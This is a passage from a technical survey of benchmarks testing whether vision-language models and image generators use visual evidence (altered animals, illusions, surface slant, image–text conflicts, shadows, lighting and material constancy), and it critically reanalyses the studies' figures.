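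Instructions helped much less. Telling the models to set aside prior knowledge and answer only from the image added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.70. As a stronger hint, the researchers showed o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%, so suppressing the prior was not enough to make this model count correctly.

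With the same help, GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but some of that gain may have come from guessing. A model that has just seen a five-legged example and been told that the next animal is unusual can answer "five" without counting, and it would be right for the three quarters of the animals that are mammals. Giving the same hint with normal animals would show how much of the gain came from guessing.

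The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model answered "four" for nearly every image. They conclude that the encoder's output captures the extra leg but the language model overrides it. However, if only the five-legged images were edited, the classifier may have used traces of the editing.

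Newer models have done better on parts of the benchmark. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animal legs. Grok 4 scored 17.71%. AnotherWrapper (2026), a model and price comparison site, lists far higher scores for three ByteDance models: 83.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro, 68.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo and 58.4% for Seed 2.0 Mini. Those scores may come from different prompts and scoring than the original ones, and developers have had time to train on the public images or similar ones. Testing the newer models on a new set of altered images would show whether they respond to visual changes in general, but the listed scores are enough reason not to treat 17% as current VLM performance.

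In a further test, the five original models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were right for every unaltered image but for only 25.11% of the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%. But the correct answer was "yes" for all the originals and "no" for all the altered images, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

### Reversed questions and matched illusions

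Asking the opposite question exposes such a preference. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* asks opposite questions using VI-Probe, a test set built from 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model that recognises the figure can answer "the same size" from memory. VI-Probe also includes altered versions in which the two circles differ in size.

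The researchers made 870 original images and altered each at ten strengths. They also made matched controls without the pattern that induces the illusion. The Ebbinghaus controls, for example, show only the two central circles. For every image, they asked both whether the targets were the same and whether they were different.

Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) is the share of images for which a model gives opposite answers to the two questions, as it should. Random yes/no answers would give a PFC of 50%. Consistent answers can both be wrong, such as "yes" to "same" and "no" to "different" when there is a difference. Across the image types in this test, GPT-5 had a PFC of 92.32%, but both of its answers were right for only 61.24% of the images. For another 31.08%, its answers were consistent but wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions for 46.82% of the images, so its answer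 to either question alone is weak evidence of what it detected.

From here on, the study counts an image as correct only if both answers are right. Guessing each answer independently would score 25%. A model that always answers both questions as if the targets were the same would score 100% on images where they are the same and 0% on images where they differ.

To separate the effect of the famous pattern from that of the size change, the researchers define an illusion multiplier:

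R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / (|A(original control) − A(altered control)| + 0.001)

Here A is accuracy as a fraction, and the small constant prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls:

R = 0.8727 / (0.4431 + 0.001) = 1.97

The alteration therefore reduced GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the illusion pattern was present. The table shows the corresponding figures for five of the 15 models.

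| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

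*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* interprets an R above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R below 1 as weak vision, and an R near 1 as competition between the two. But R can't separate these causes that clearly. GPT-5 lost 44 points on the controls, which contain no famous pattern to recall. That loss could come from poor discrimination of sizes or a habit of answering "the same" in doubtful cases, and that weakness presumably also contributes to the 87-point fall on the illusions.

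The comparison between altered images is the best evidence that the pattern has an effect. GPT-5 was right on 52.24% of the altered controls and 4.45% of the altered illusions, a difference of about 48 points. Recall of the standard answer would explain this gap. The extra circles and lines might also explain it, because they clutter the figure and could interfere with the comparison the model has to make, even if it had never encountered the illusion. A control with the same circles in an unfamiliar arrangement would help decide between these explanations.

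The middle and lower values of R are even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both illusions and controls, but the same visual difficulty may have affected both, so this doesn't necessarily mean that memory and vision competed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R because it did so badly on the original illusions that it had little accuracy left to lose. Its accuracy fell by about 8 and 64 points on the two sets, although the paper describes these drops as nearly identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on the altered illusions than on the originals, which R doesn't show because it uses the absolute value.

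The researchers also marked the strength of alteration at which people detect about 95% of the changes. Most models failed on the illusions before that point but did reasonably well on the controls, which supports the view that the changes were visible enough and that the pattern caused the failures. But GPT-5's accuracy on the controls dropped from about 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger. A larger difference between two circles should be easier to detect, so the strength scale may not measure visibility well enough to support this argument.

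In another experiment, the models were told to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on the altered images but lost 84.30 on the originals. The paper takes the gain as evidence that memory had suppressed the model's visual ability. But switching from mostly answering "the same" to mostly answering "different" would produce a similar gain and loss, and GPT-5's average over the two versions fell by about 10 points. The instruction changed GPT-5's preferred answer without making it better at telling equal from unequal targets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both versions, by 26.45 points on the originals and 13.30 on the altered images.

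Adding alignment marks or measuring grids to the pictures raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models and lowered it on the altered versions for 12. Better measurement should have raised accuracy on both. The marks may have made the illusions easier to recognise, as the researchers suggest, or made the models more inclined to answer "the same".

### Whether answers move in proportion to the evidence

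A count changes from "four" to "five" in a single step, but a faithful answer about a continuous property, such as the angle of a surface, should change gradually as the evidence does. *Anchored, Not Graded* tests this with pictures of two flat surfaces joined at a fold, like an open book. Identical polka dots cover both surfaces, with no shading, outline or colour, so the only clue to the slant is how the dots shrink and flatten across the picture. Knowing what things usually look like is little help because the pictures show no familiar object.

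The researchers varied the slant, the field of view (how wide an angle the picture covers) and whether the fold was a ridge or a valley. They scattered the dots differently in each picture, so the answer should change with the slant and stay the same when only the dots move. The models had to estimate the physical slant ρ, the angle between each surface and a plane facing the viewer. It follows from the optical slant σ, which is measured relative to the line of sight:

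ρ = σ − FOV/4 for a ridge, and ρ = σ + FOV/4 for a valley

With an optical slant of 40 degrees and a field of view of 40 degrees, the physical slant is 30 degrees for a ridge and 50 degrees for a valley. A model therefore needs to combine the local distortion of the dots with the overall shape.

People aren't accurate at judging slant either. Earlier experiments found a gain of about 0.56, meaning that people judge a 50-degree slant to be about 28 degrees. Their answers still rise with the true slant, and for regular dots they tell ridges from valleys about 86% of the time. Scoring only the size of the error could fail to distinguish this consistent underestimation from answers that don't change with the slant at all.

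The VLMs mostly gave the same few round values, usually 0 or ±45 degrees, whatever the picture showed. In the test of 12 additional models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 degrees for 301 of the 400 pictures, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 0 for 274. The 12 also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. None had an R² above 0.16 against the true slant, and the mean was 0.04. Their accuracy at telling ridges from valleys ranged from 46% to 58%. In the experiments with the original six model families, neither describing how slant distorts the dots nor supplying four labelled examples consistently improved the results.

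According to *Anchored, Not Graded*, the models have information about the slant but fail to express it as a graded number. A probe could recover slant from the visual tokens, which supports part of this explanation. But the original models also scored about 50% when they only had to choose between "ridge" and "valley", so difficulty in writing down angles can't be the whole explanation.

The pictures may also have been too unlike the models' training data. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, training it further on pictures of the same kind. After 100 passes through the training set, the mean error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, and the number of distinct answers rose from 3 to 171. Accuracy on ridges and valleys rose from 50% to 96.8%. The researchers argue that unfamiliarity can't explain the failure because the answers still clustered after training. But most of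 the failure disappeared, as one would expect if unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem.

Asking the models which of two surfaces is steeper would be a useful further test, because a model might answer correctly even if it can't give a numerical estimate of either slope.

### Weighing the picture against a document

A model can respond to visual evidence and still give it too little weight against other information. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) measured this for models that receive a photograph along with text that a search system retrieved to help with the question. In the conflict condition, the retrieved text makes a false claim. For example, a photograph of a cat might come with a caption that mentions a dog.

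The comparison is with an ideal observer, which combines evidence by the rule from Bayes' theorem: multiply the odds, or equivalently add their logarithms. Let LO be the log-odds of the document's claim against the answer shown in the image. Basavaraj and Chandel measured LO with the image alone (I), the document alone (T), both, and neither (0), then estimated two weights:

LO(I,T) − LO(0) = w_I × [LO(I) − LO(0)] + w_T × [LO(T) − LO(0)]

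If the image and the document are independent given the true answer, both weights should equal 1. A blurred photograph already produces smaller log-odds, so it doesn't need a smaller weight. The researchers varied the strength of the image evidence by applying three levels of blur to the whole picture.

Suppose a model initially assigns "cat" and "dog" equal probability, the photograph alone makes "cat" nine times as likely as "dog", and the document alone makes "dog" three times as likely as "cat". For an ideal observer, the odds of "cat" would be 9/3, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With the weights estimated for LLaVA-1.6, the odds are 9^0.63 / 3^0.78, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. With the weights for InternVL3, the odds are about 3.7 to 1, or 79%.

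The study tested four open models on 2,000 questions about objects, attributes and spatial relations, and on 816 flip pairs. In one half of a pair, the image shows a cat and the document mentions a dog, and in the other half the animals are swapped. The last three columns of the table show how often each model followed the document both times, followed the image both times, or named the same thing both times.

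| Model | w_I | w_T | w_T / w_I | Document twice | Image twice | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

Relative to what each source contributed alone, both LLaVA models gave the document more weight than the image, while InternVL3 did the opposite. Since all four models saw the same questions, pictures and documents, the results show that such models can differ substantially in how they resolve the same conflict between image and document. They also show why one conflicting example isn't enough, since a model that answers "dog" for a photo of a cat captioned "dog" may have followed the caption, or it may answer "dog" in both halves of the pair.

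When a model gives the same answer twice, Basavaraj and Chandel attribute this to a prior, meaning a preference for that concept. Some of these repeated answers may have another cause. If the cat is easy to recognise and the dog in the other photograph is partly hidden, a model could answer "cat" both times without preferring cats, by following the image in the first case and the document in the second.

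The weights also have weaknesses. The researchers measured the effect of the document alone by pairing it with a blank grey picture, but a blank picture can itself disrupt the answers, as it did in the size-estimation study by Meivar and colleagues. The ideal observer's simple sum explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in the log-odds, so a model's response to a particular conflict can be far from the prediction.

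Basavaraj and Chandel also report that the models abandoned between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers when a false document replaced the true one. They call those original answers illusorily grounded, which is too strong, because a model may have used the image properly and then followed the false document. When they discarded the document and used the model's image-only answer, accuracy on the conflict questions rose to between about 68% and 75%, so the models could often answer from the image alone.

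For scene properties, the results from the four models demonstrate the method more than they show how VLMs behave in general. The models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the three larger ones ran with their parameters rounded to 4 bits to save memory. The weight w_T measures only how strongly a model relies on a document it has just read, not how strongly it relies on what it learned in training, such as that bananas are yellow. To measure reliance on training, a tester would need to vary the strength of the visual evidence with no document present and compare the model's answers with its prior.

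The researchers ran one newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 96.8% with true documents to 60.2% with false ones, and it repeated the false claim in 33.8% of its answers. The researchers couldn't estimate the model's weights because its programming interface doesn't return answer probabilities.

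## Can models work out where the light comes from?

A single cast shadow can reveal where the light comes from, which makes light direction well suited to testing by editing a picture and asking the model again. A researcher can remove or reverse the shadow, leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, and see whether the model can still work out the direction from the other evidence.

### What shadows, shading and highlights reveal

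A cast shadow extends away from the light. If the shadow of a post on level ground runs to the right, the light is on the left. The shadow's length shows how high the light is. A post one metre tall casts a one-metre shadow when the light is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a two-metre shadow when it is about 27 degrees above. Perspective changes the shadow's length and angle in a photograph, so finding the light's true direction requires some idea of how the ground lies.

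In sunlight, shadows on level ground are parallel, so one object's shadow shows where its neighbour's should fall. Near a lamp, shadows fan out, so one object's shadow is a less direct guide to its neighbour's.

Shading gives a clue to the light's direction even when no shadow is visible. A matte ball is brightest where its surface faces the light and darkens as the surface turns away. The brightest point is hard to locate, though, because the surface 10 degrees away from it is only 1.5% darker. Yu, Agarwala and colleagues (2023) explain in *Accidental Light Probes* that matte surfaces also blur the lighting. A room full of them therefore reveals little about the finer pattern of light.

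A highlight on a shiny surface shows the light's direction more precisely. It appears where the surface faces halfway between the camera and the light. If the highlight on a glossy ball sits where the surface is turned 20 degrees away from the camera, the light's direction is 40 degrees away from the camera's. This calculation requires knowing the shape of the surface at that point. Yu and colleagues recovered lighting from drinks cans in ordinary photographs, but only after scanning each can's shape and measuring its material. They then adjusted the lighting and position of a virtual can until it matched the real one.

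### How ShadowBench removes and reverses a shadow

Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) built a test called ShadowBench, which they describe in *Where Did the Light Come From?*. They started with pairs of real photographs, one showing an empty background and the other showing the same background with an object in it. The difference between the two reveals how strongly the object's shadow darkens each pixel:

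α = 1 − (brightness with the object / brightness without it)

If a patch of paving has a brightness of 0.6 in the empty photograph and 0.24 in the object's shadow, α is 1 − 0.24/0.6 = 0.6. Multiplying the brightness of the empty paving by 1 − α recreates the shadow.

The researchers used this shadow layer to make three versions of each scene. The correct version contains the object and its shadow, and the removed version contains the object without its shadow. In the mirrored version, they flipped the object and its shadow from left to right but left the background unchanged, so the shadow conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene. If the flipped object floated in the air or cut into something, an annotator moved it to the nearest plausible place.

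An automatic check for changes in the camera, background or lighting reduced the collection from 2,715 scenes to 1,098. Three annotators then rejected scenes with unusable photographs or badly separated objects, leaving 458. The correct answer for each scene is a direction in the picture, not the position of a lamp in the room. To define it, the annotators marked where the shadow starts at the object's base, and the researchers took the angle from that point to the centre of the shadow.

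The models had three tasks:

- **Reading:** say which way a visible shadow extends, with two, three or five directions to choose from.
- **Inferring:** say which way the shadow would extend after the researchers have removed it, choosing from left, down and right.
- **Validating:** judge whether a shadow is consistent with the scene, either with a yes or no for one picture or by choosing between the correct and mirrored versions (a 2AFC).

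Morita and colleagues tested 19 open VLMs and two commercial ones, which they ran in June 2026. Three master's students each answered questions about 80 scenes per task. All scores are balanced accuracies.

| Task | Gemini-3.1-pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-12B | Humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, two directions | 92.4% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Reading, three directions | 88.6% | 81.7% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 33.3% |
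| Reading, five directions | 74.8% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 84.7% | 20.0% |
| Inferring, three directions | 50.8% | 46.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
| Validating, yes/no | 52.4% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 50.0% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Validating, 2AFC | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.3% | 56.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

Reading a shadow only requires finding a dark patch and seeing which side of the object it is on. These four models do that well, although some of the smallest open models scored no better than chance. Removing the shadow lowered Gemini's score by about 38 points and the students' by less than eight. So the scenes usually contain enough other evidence for people to work out the light's direction, but the models make little use of it.

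The paper overstates the result in describing every model as falling to within a few points of chance on the inference task. GPT-5 scored 13 points above chance, and four of the open models scored 8 to 11 points above.

### Constant answers and what they can hide

Many of the low scores came from models that gave nearly the same answer every time. Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84% of the scenes without shadows. It was correct for 93% of the scenes where the answer was "right", 28% where it was "down" and 10% where it was "left", an average of 43.8%. A model that always answered "right" would score 33.3%. Of the 19 open models, 14 chose a single direction for at least 80% of the scenes. The mean score stayed at 35.6% when the options were reordered, so their order doesn't explain the low scores.

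In the yes/no test, GPT-5 classified the shadow as consistent in 92% of cases, while Gemma-4-12B classified it as inconsistent almost every time. Such one-sided answers leave balanced accuracy at about 50%. Gemma-4-31B answered yes and no equally often but still scored only 51.3%.

The 2AFC deals with this problem by showing each pair twice, with the pictures swapped the second time. A model that always picks the picture on the right is correct in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50%. Eleven of the open models picked the same side at least 90% of the time.

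Morita and colleagues conclude that these habits don't hide any sensitivity to the shadow. Their evidence is that the median model was correct in both orders for only 4.85% of the pairs, whereas random guessing would give 25%. But 25% is too high a baseline for a model that prefers one side. GPT-5, for example, picked the same side 85% of the time. If it did so regardless of the pictures, it would be correct in both orders for about 0.85 × 0.15 = 13% of the pairs, and wrong in both orders equally often.

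A better test is whether a model gets both orders right more often than it gets both wrong. The published scores are enough to calculate this, because accuracy equals the share of pairs with two correct answers plus half the share with one.

| Model | Correct in both orders | Correct in one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 45.5% | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 29.2% | 53.6% | 17.2% |
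| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23.8% | 62.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 73.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.2% | 96.2% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 was correct in both orders for about 79 pairs and wrong in both for about 41. If it couldn't tell the correct picture from the mirrored one, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. GPT-5 therefore has some sensitivity to the difference, but its preference for one side mostly hides this. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also show some sensitivity. Gemma-4-12B has little preference for a side, picking the same one 52% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a moderate preference, at 61%. Gemma-4-31B shows almost no sign of telling the pictures apart. According to the paper's text, every open model scored within 3 points of chance on this test, but its table lists Gemma-4-12B at 56.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 55.2% and two others above 53%.

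Even if a model really can tell them apart, it might not be using the lighting. Mirroring an object reverses any writing on it and can move it to the other side of the scene. A model could detect a backwards label on a bottle, or a chair facing away from its table, without using the shadow. The students and Gemini could have used these cues too.

### Shadows removed, rotated and redrawn

The researchers ran several controls to test other explanations for the poor results. One tested whether the models ignore shadows altogether, by having them choose between the correct picture and the same picture with the shadow removed. The open models averaged 79.9%, compared with 51.4% when choosing between correct and mirrored shadows. They evidently respond to a missing shadow, although they could also succeed by picking whichever picture looks more complete.

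In a related test, the researchers made the object's shadow gradually darker and asked the models whether the object cast a visible shadow. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for 31.9% of the pictures with no shadow and 93.9% of those with the shadow at full strength. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B were 75.3% and 100%. Both models respond to the shadow's strength, but Qwen3-VL-8B also often reports a shadow when there is none.

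The mirroring itself might also make the conflict with the background harder to detect, because it moves the object's shading along with its shadow, so the two still agree. The researchers therefore left the object unchanged and rotated only its shadow, making three altered pictures per scene. The open models' average rose to 64.0%.

That doesn't prove the models were using the light. A rotated shadow no longer has an outline the object could cast, and some ended up partly hidden or in implausible places. After the researchers removed pairs in which the altered shadow was much less visible, the average fell to 60.7%. It fell to 57.1% when they also required clean editing, which left only 112 of the 1,374 pairs. People scored 94.4% on screened pairs. Morita and colleagues take this as proof that the lighting alone is enough to decide the answer, but people could also have used the mismatched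 outline.

To fix the outline, they placed the object and its rotated shadow on a white background and had an image editor, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, redraw the shadow. The white background kept the editor from using the scene's lighting to correct the direction. The researchers then put the new shadow back into the photograph. Annotators judged 98 of the 1,374 results free of visible flaws, and the open models averaged 52.3% on those. This supports the view that clues other than lighting explain most of the 64.0%, although such strict selection may also have left images that differ from the rest in difficulty.

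The last control was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. One version gave a general instruction, and the other listed clues to consider, such as neighbouring shadows and the sky. Each version raised the open models' mean inference score by only 0.4 points. Some models' scores changed much more with the list of clues. Gemma-4-12B gained 7.5 points and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 7.6.

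### An image editor draws the missing shadow

One experiment gave the difficult part of the task to an image generator. The VLM received a scene without the shadow and wrote an instruction asking FLUX.1-Kontext-dev to add one, without saying which way it should fall. The VLM then read the shadow's direction from the edited picture.

With this help, the open models' mean score on the inference task rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and all 19 models improved. Gemma-4-31B rose from 42.0% to 79.7%. It also improved when it read shadows from three other image editors, scoring between 61.0% and 79.0%.

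Breaking the task into drawing and reading might have helped even if the editor knew nothing about the light. To check this, the researchers tested ten of the VLMs with the editor's shadow replaced by one pointing in a random direction. The models' answers matched the true direction 30.7% of the time, slightly below chance, but matched the random shadow's direction 53.9% of the time. The models scored 65.0% with the editor's own shadows and 67.9% with shadows inserted in the true direction, so reading errors seem to limit the result more than drawing errors do.

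Annotators who didn't know the correct answers also judged the editor's shadows directly. By their judgments, 85.9% of the shadows pointed in the correct direction out of three. The students inferred the direction correctly about as often.

These checks are good evidence that the editor responds to lighting cues in the photograph. The VLM's instruction might still help the editor slightly by describing the scene, even without naming a direction. Giving the editor the same instruction for every scene would show whether it does.

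The researchers used a similar procedure for validation. The editor drew a shadow, and the VLM chose the picture, correct or mirrored, that matched the result. The mean score rose from 51.4% to 73.5%. This gain is harder to interpret because in the mirrored picture, the object is mirrored too. If the editor started from the version with the shadow removed, as in the inference test, the object in its result would have the same position and orientation as in the correct picture. A VLM could then find the match from the object alone. A random-direction check would have exposed this shortcut, but the researchers do not report one for this task.

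### Missing knowledge or knowledge out of reach?

Morita and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack knowledge about the direction of shadows and that image generators have it. They attribute the difference to training. A model can learn to describe pictures without learning where shadows should fall, but learning to reproduce pictures requires placing the shadows.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The VLMs and the editors differ in data and architecture as well as training objective, and the researchers didn't train models that differed only in that objective.

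The results also leave open whether the VLMs contain information about the light's direction. The editor's success shows that the photographs contain enough evidence and that a different network can use it. A VLM's vision encoder might record the same evidence in a form that its language model can't use, as *Anchored, Not Graded* suggests for surface slant. The failure of step-by-step prompting is consistent with this, because writing more text helps only if the language model can access the information. The VLMs that were correct in both orders more often than wrong in both may contain some information about the light that isn't apparent from their usual answers.

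A probe trained on the scenes without shadows could help locate the problem. If it recovered the light's direction from the visual tokens, a fix would need to help the language model use that information. If it failed, the problem would more likely be in the vision encoder.

### Recovering the light from painted spheres

ShadowBench measures light direction coarsely, since each of its three options covers at least 90 degrees. We can measure it much more finely by having a generator paint a ball into a photograph, because the shading or reflections on the ball show the lighting the generator used.

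Film-makers and researchers have long photographed chrome balls to record the lighting of real scenes. In *DiffusionLight*, Phongthawee, Chinchuthakun and colleagues (2023) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL paint such a ball into an existing photograph. They trained it further to paint darker exposures of the same ball, which reveal bright lamps that a normal exposure would show as plain white. In a preliminary test, *DiffusionLight-Turbo* (2025) found that the painted ball changed with its position in the picture, as a real one would.

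In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used the idea to test 16 image generators, with matte grey balls instead of chrome ones. Their photographs come from a collection of indoor scenes in which a flash lights each scene from many directions, with a real matte ball and a real chrome ball in view. Filtering left 23,023 photographs of 1,006 scenes, though they tested some commercial generators on only a subset.

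The researchers covered both balls with flat grey discs and asked each generator to paint matte spheres there, with shading that suited the scene. They then adjusted the material and lighting of a computer-rendered sphere until it matched the painted one. The error is the angle between the light direction in that render and the true direction. They found the true direction from the small highlight on the real matte ball, which is slightly glossy.

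| Generator | Median error in light direction |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | 11.38° |
| Z-Image Turbo | 11.92° |
| FLUX.2 | 15.80° |
| HiDream | 24.77° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | 28.17° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 34.84° |

The measurement contributes to these errors. On computer-rendered balls with a known light, the fitting method had a median error of 2.55 degrees. On photographs of the real balls, its answers differed from those based on the highlight by a median of 9.35 degrees, which Giroux and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the measurement error. The best two generators had errors of 11 to 12 degrees, so they are close to the limit of what the test can detect.

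Newer and larger generators weren't consistently better. FLUX.1 Fill came out in November 2024 and still beat every later model in the comparison.

The generators also tended to paint light that came from too close to the front. The researchers plotted the true sideways angle against the painted one and fitted a line. An unbiased generator would have a slope of 1, but the median slope was 1.79. At that slope, a ball painted with light 30 degrees to one side corresponds to real light about 54 degrees to that side. The best two generators had slopes of about 1.4. With the three worst models excluded, the typical error was about 12 degrees for light from the front and 42 degrees for light from above and behind.

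A prior for frontal light would produce this pattern. A generator that ignored the photograph and always painted frontal light would also do well on front-lit scenes. The study doesn't give the median error such a generator would have across the whole collection, so the weaker generators' scores are hard to judge. The best two generators followed the true light direction over a wide range of angles, so a constant answer can't explain their results.

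Because each photograph had two balls, the researchers could also check whether the generators changed the light correctly from one place to the other. For 12 of the 16 generators, the painted change differed from the real one by a median of 5 degrees or less. The researchers see this as evidence that the generators represent the lighting of the whole scene. But the errors may be small because the real change is small. Stable Diffusion 2.0 painted little variation between the two places, according to the paper, and still underestimated the change by a median of only 7.3 degrees, which is not much worse than 5.

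All of these figures exclude photographs for which the model failed to produce a usable ball. In a test on part of the collection, Z-Image Turbo produced one for 98.9% of the photographs, but Qwen Edit did so for only 34.3%. In the rest, the ball was missing, in the wrong place or too poor to measure. All the scenes were indoors and had one dominant light, and none was lit from directly behind.

Errors of this size may not matter to viewers. Giroux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people began to notice inconsistent lighting only when the directions differed by about 30 to 40 degrees. Training a generator to make convincing pictures might therefore do little to make its lighting more accurate.

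### Switching on a lamp

A painted ball tests whether a generator can infer the light from a scene. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction, from light to scene. They photographed about 1,000 pairs of indoor views, with a lamp on in one picture and off in the other, then gave an image editor one picture from each pair and asked it to produce the other. The editor has to work out which surfaces the lamp would brighten and where new shadows would fall, but it doesn't have to find the light because the lamp is always visible.

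Comparing the pixels directly would penalise an editor for choosing a brighter bulb or changing the camera's exposure. To avoid this, the researchers divided the lamp-on picture by the lamp-off picture. If a patch of wall has a brightness of 0.2 with the lamp off and 0.6 with it on, the ratio is 3. Let R be the real ratio at a given pixel and G the ratio in the edited version. If the editor adds the right pattern of light but makes the lamp C times as strong and multiplies the existing light by K, then

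G = C × (R − 1) + K

C and K are the same everywhere in the picture, so subtracting the median from each set of ratios and dividing by the set's typical spread removes both. Any remaining difference is an error in where the light falls.

Küchler and colleagues found large differences among the six editors they tested. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, produced images very close to the real photographs. All six made more errors in areas that received little light from the lamp. The researchers also tried using VLMs to judge the edits, since other benchmarks use them to assess whether lighting looks plausible, but found them unsuitable for checking light at the level of individual pixels.

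## Can models tell a surface's material and colour from the light falling on it?

A steel kettle shows sharp reflections beside a sunny window and looks dull on an overcast day, although the steel is the same. To judge what the kettle is made of, a model has to attribute part of the pattern in the image to the surface and the rest to the light and the kettle's shape. Constancy is the ability to recognise that a surface is the same when the light, shape or viewpoint changes.

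### Gloss, roughness and metal

*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026) defines gloss as the impression of shine that mirror-like reflections give. Gloss in this sense is a perception, and its main physical counterpart is specular reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects as a mirror does.

Roughness is unevenness too fine to see, which scatters reflections. A smooth plastic ball shows a small, sharp image of a nearby window, and sanding the ball spreads that image into a wide, faint patch. Metallic appearance depends partly on colour. A red plastic ball has a white highlight on a red body, whereas a gold ball has no matte colour underneath, so its colour is in its reflections.

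Lighting and shape can hide a surface's gloss. As Morimoto and colleagues point out, a shiny object can look matte in diffuse light, and so can a flat shiny panel that reflects the ground instead of the sun. Matte surfaces are less often mistaken for shiny ones, because a surface with low specular reflectance can hardly produce strong highlights.

The designer of a rendered scene sets the roughness of each surface, so the correct answer is known exactly, and a researcher can change the light while keeping everything else fixed. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) say in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* that rendering also let them vary each factor independently and make sure that the raw pixel values didn't reveal the gloss. But only the settings are exact, and doubling the roughness setting doesn't necessarily make a surface look twice as rough.

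### Matching materials under new light and on new shapes

Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *APPCON-BENCH*, used rendering to test whether VLMs have constancy for materials. They took 15 base materials and gave each one three levels of roughness and three of metallic appearance, which makes 15 × 3 × 3 = 135 materials. They put these on ten shapes: a sphere, an irregular blob, and spheres with ridges or bumps at four spacings each. Six panoramic recordings of real places supplied the light. Many of the possible comparisons would be too easy to reveal much, so the researchers chose 3,000 trials by estimated difficulty and divided them among five tasks:

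1. Choose which of two objects has the same material as a reference object.
2. Make the same choice with additional objects in view as context.
3. Choose among three objects, again with context.
4. Find every match among six objects, of which up to two are correct.
5. Look at a pair of objects and judge whether the material is the same, which object looks glossier and which looks more metallic.

In the first three tasks, all the candidates have the same shape and lighting, but either the shape or the lighting differs from the reference's. A model can't succeed by picking the candidate whose overall brightness is closest to the reference's, because new lighting changes the brightness of every candidate.

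Seven people answered each trial, giving 21,000 responses from 420 participants. The researchers also ran 12 open-weight VLMs seven times on each trial. Qwen3.8-27B was the best at matching. The two LLaVA-1.6 models did worst, scoring 49.9% on the first task, where guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Who answered | Overall | Changed light | Changed shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two candidates | Humans | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
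| | Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| 2. Two candidates, context | Humans | 77.3% | 74.4% | 80.1% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.5% | 76.8% | 72.3% |
| 3. Three candidates, context | Humans | 63.7% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 63.1% | 55.8% |

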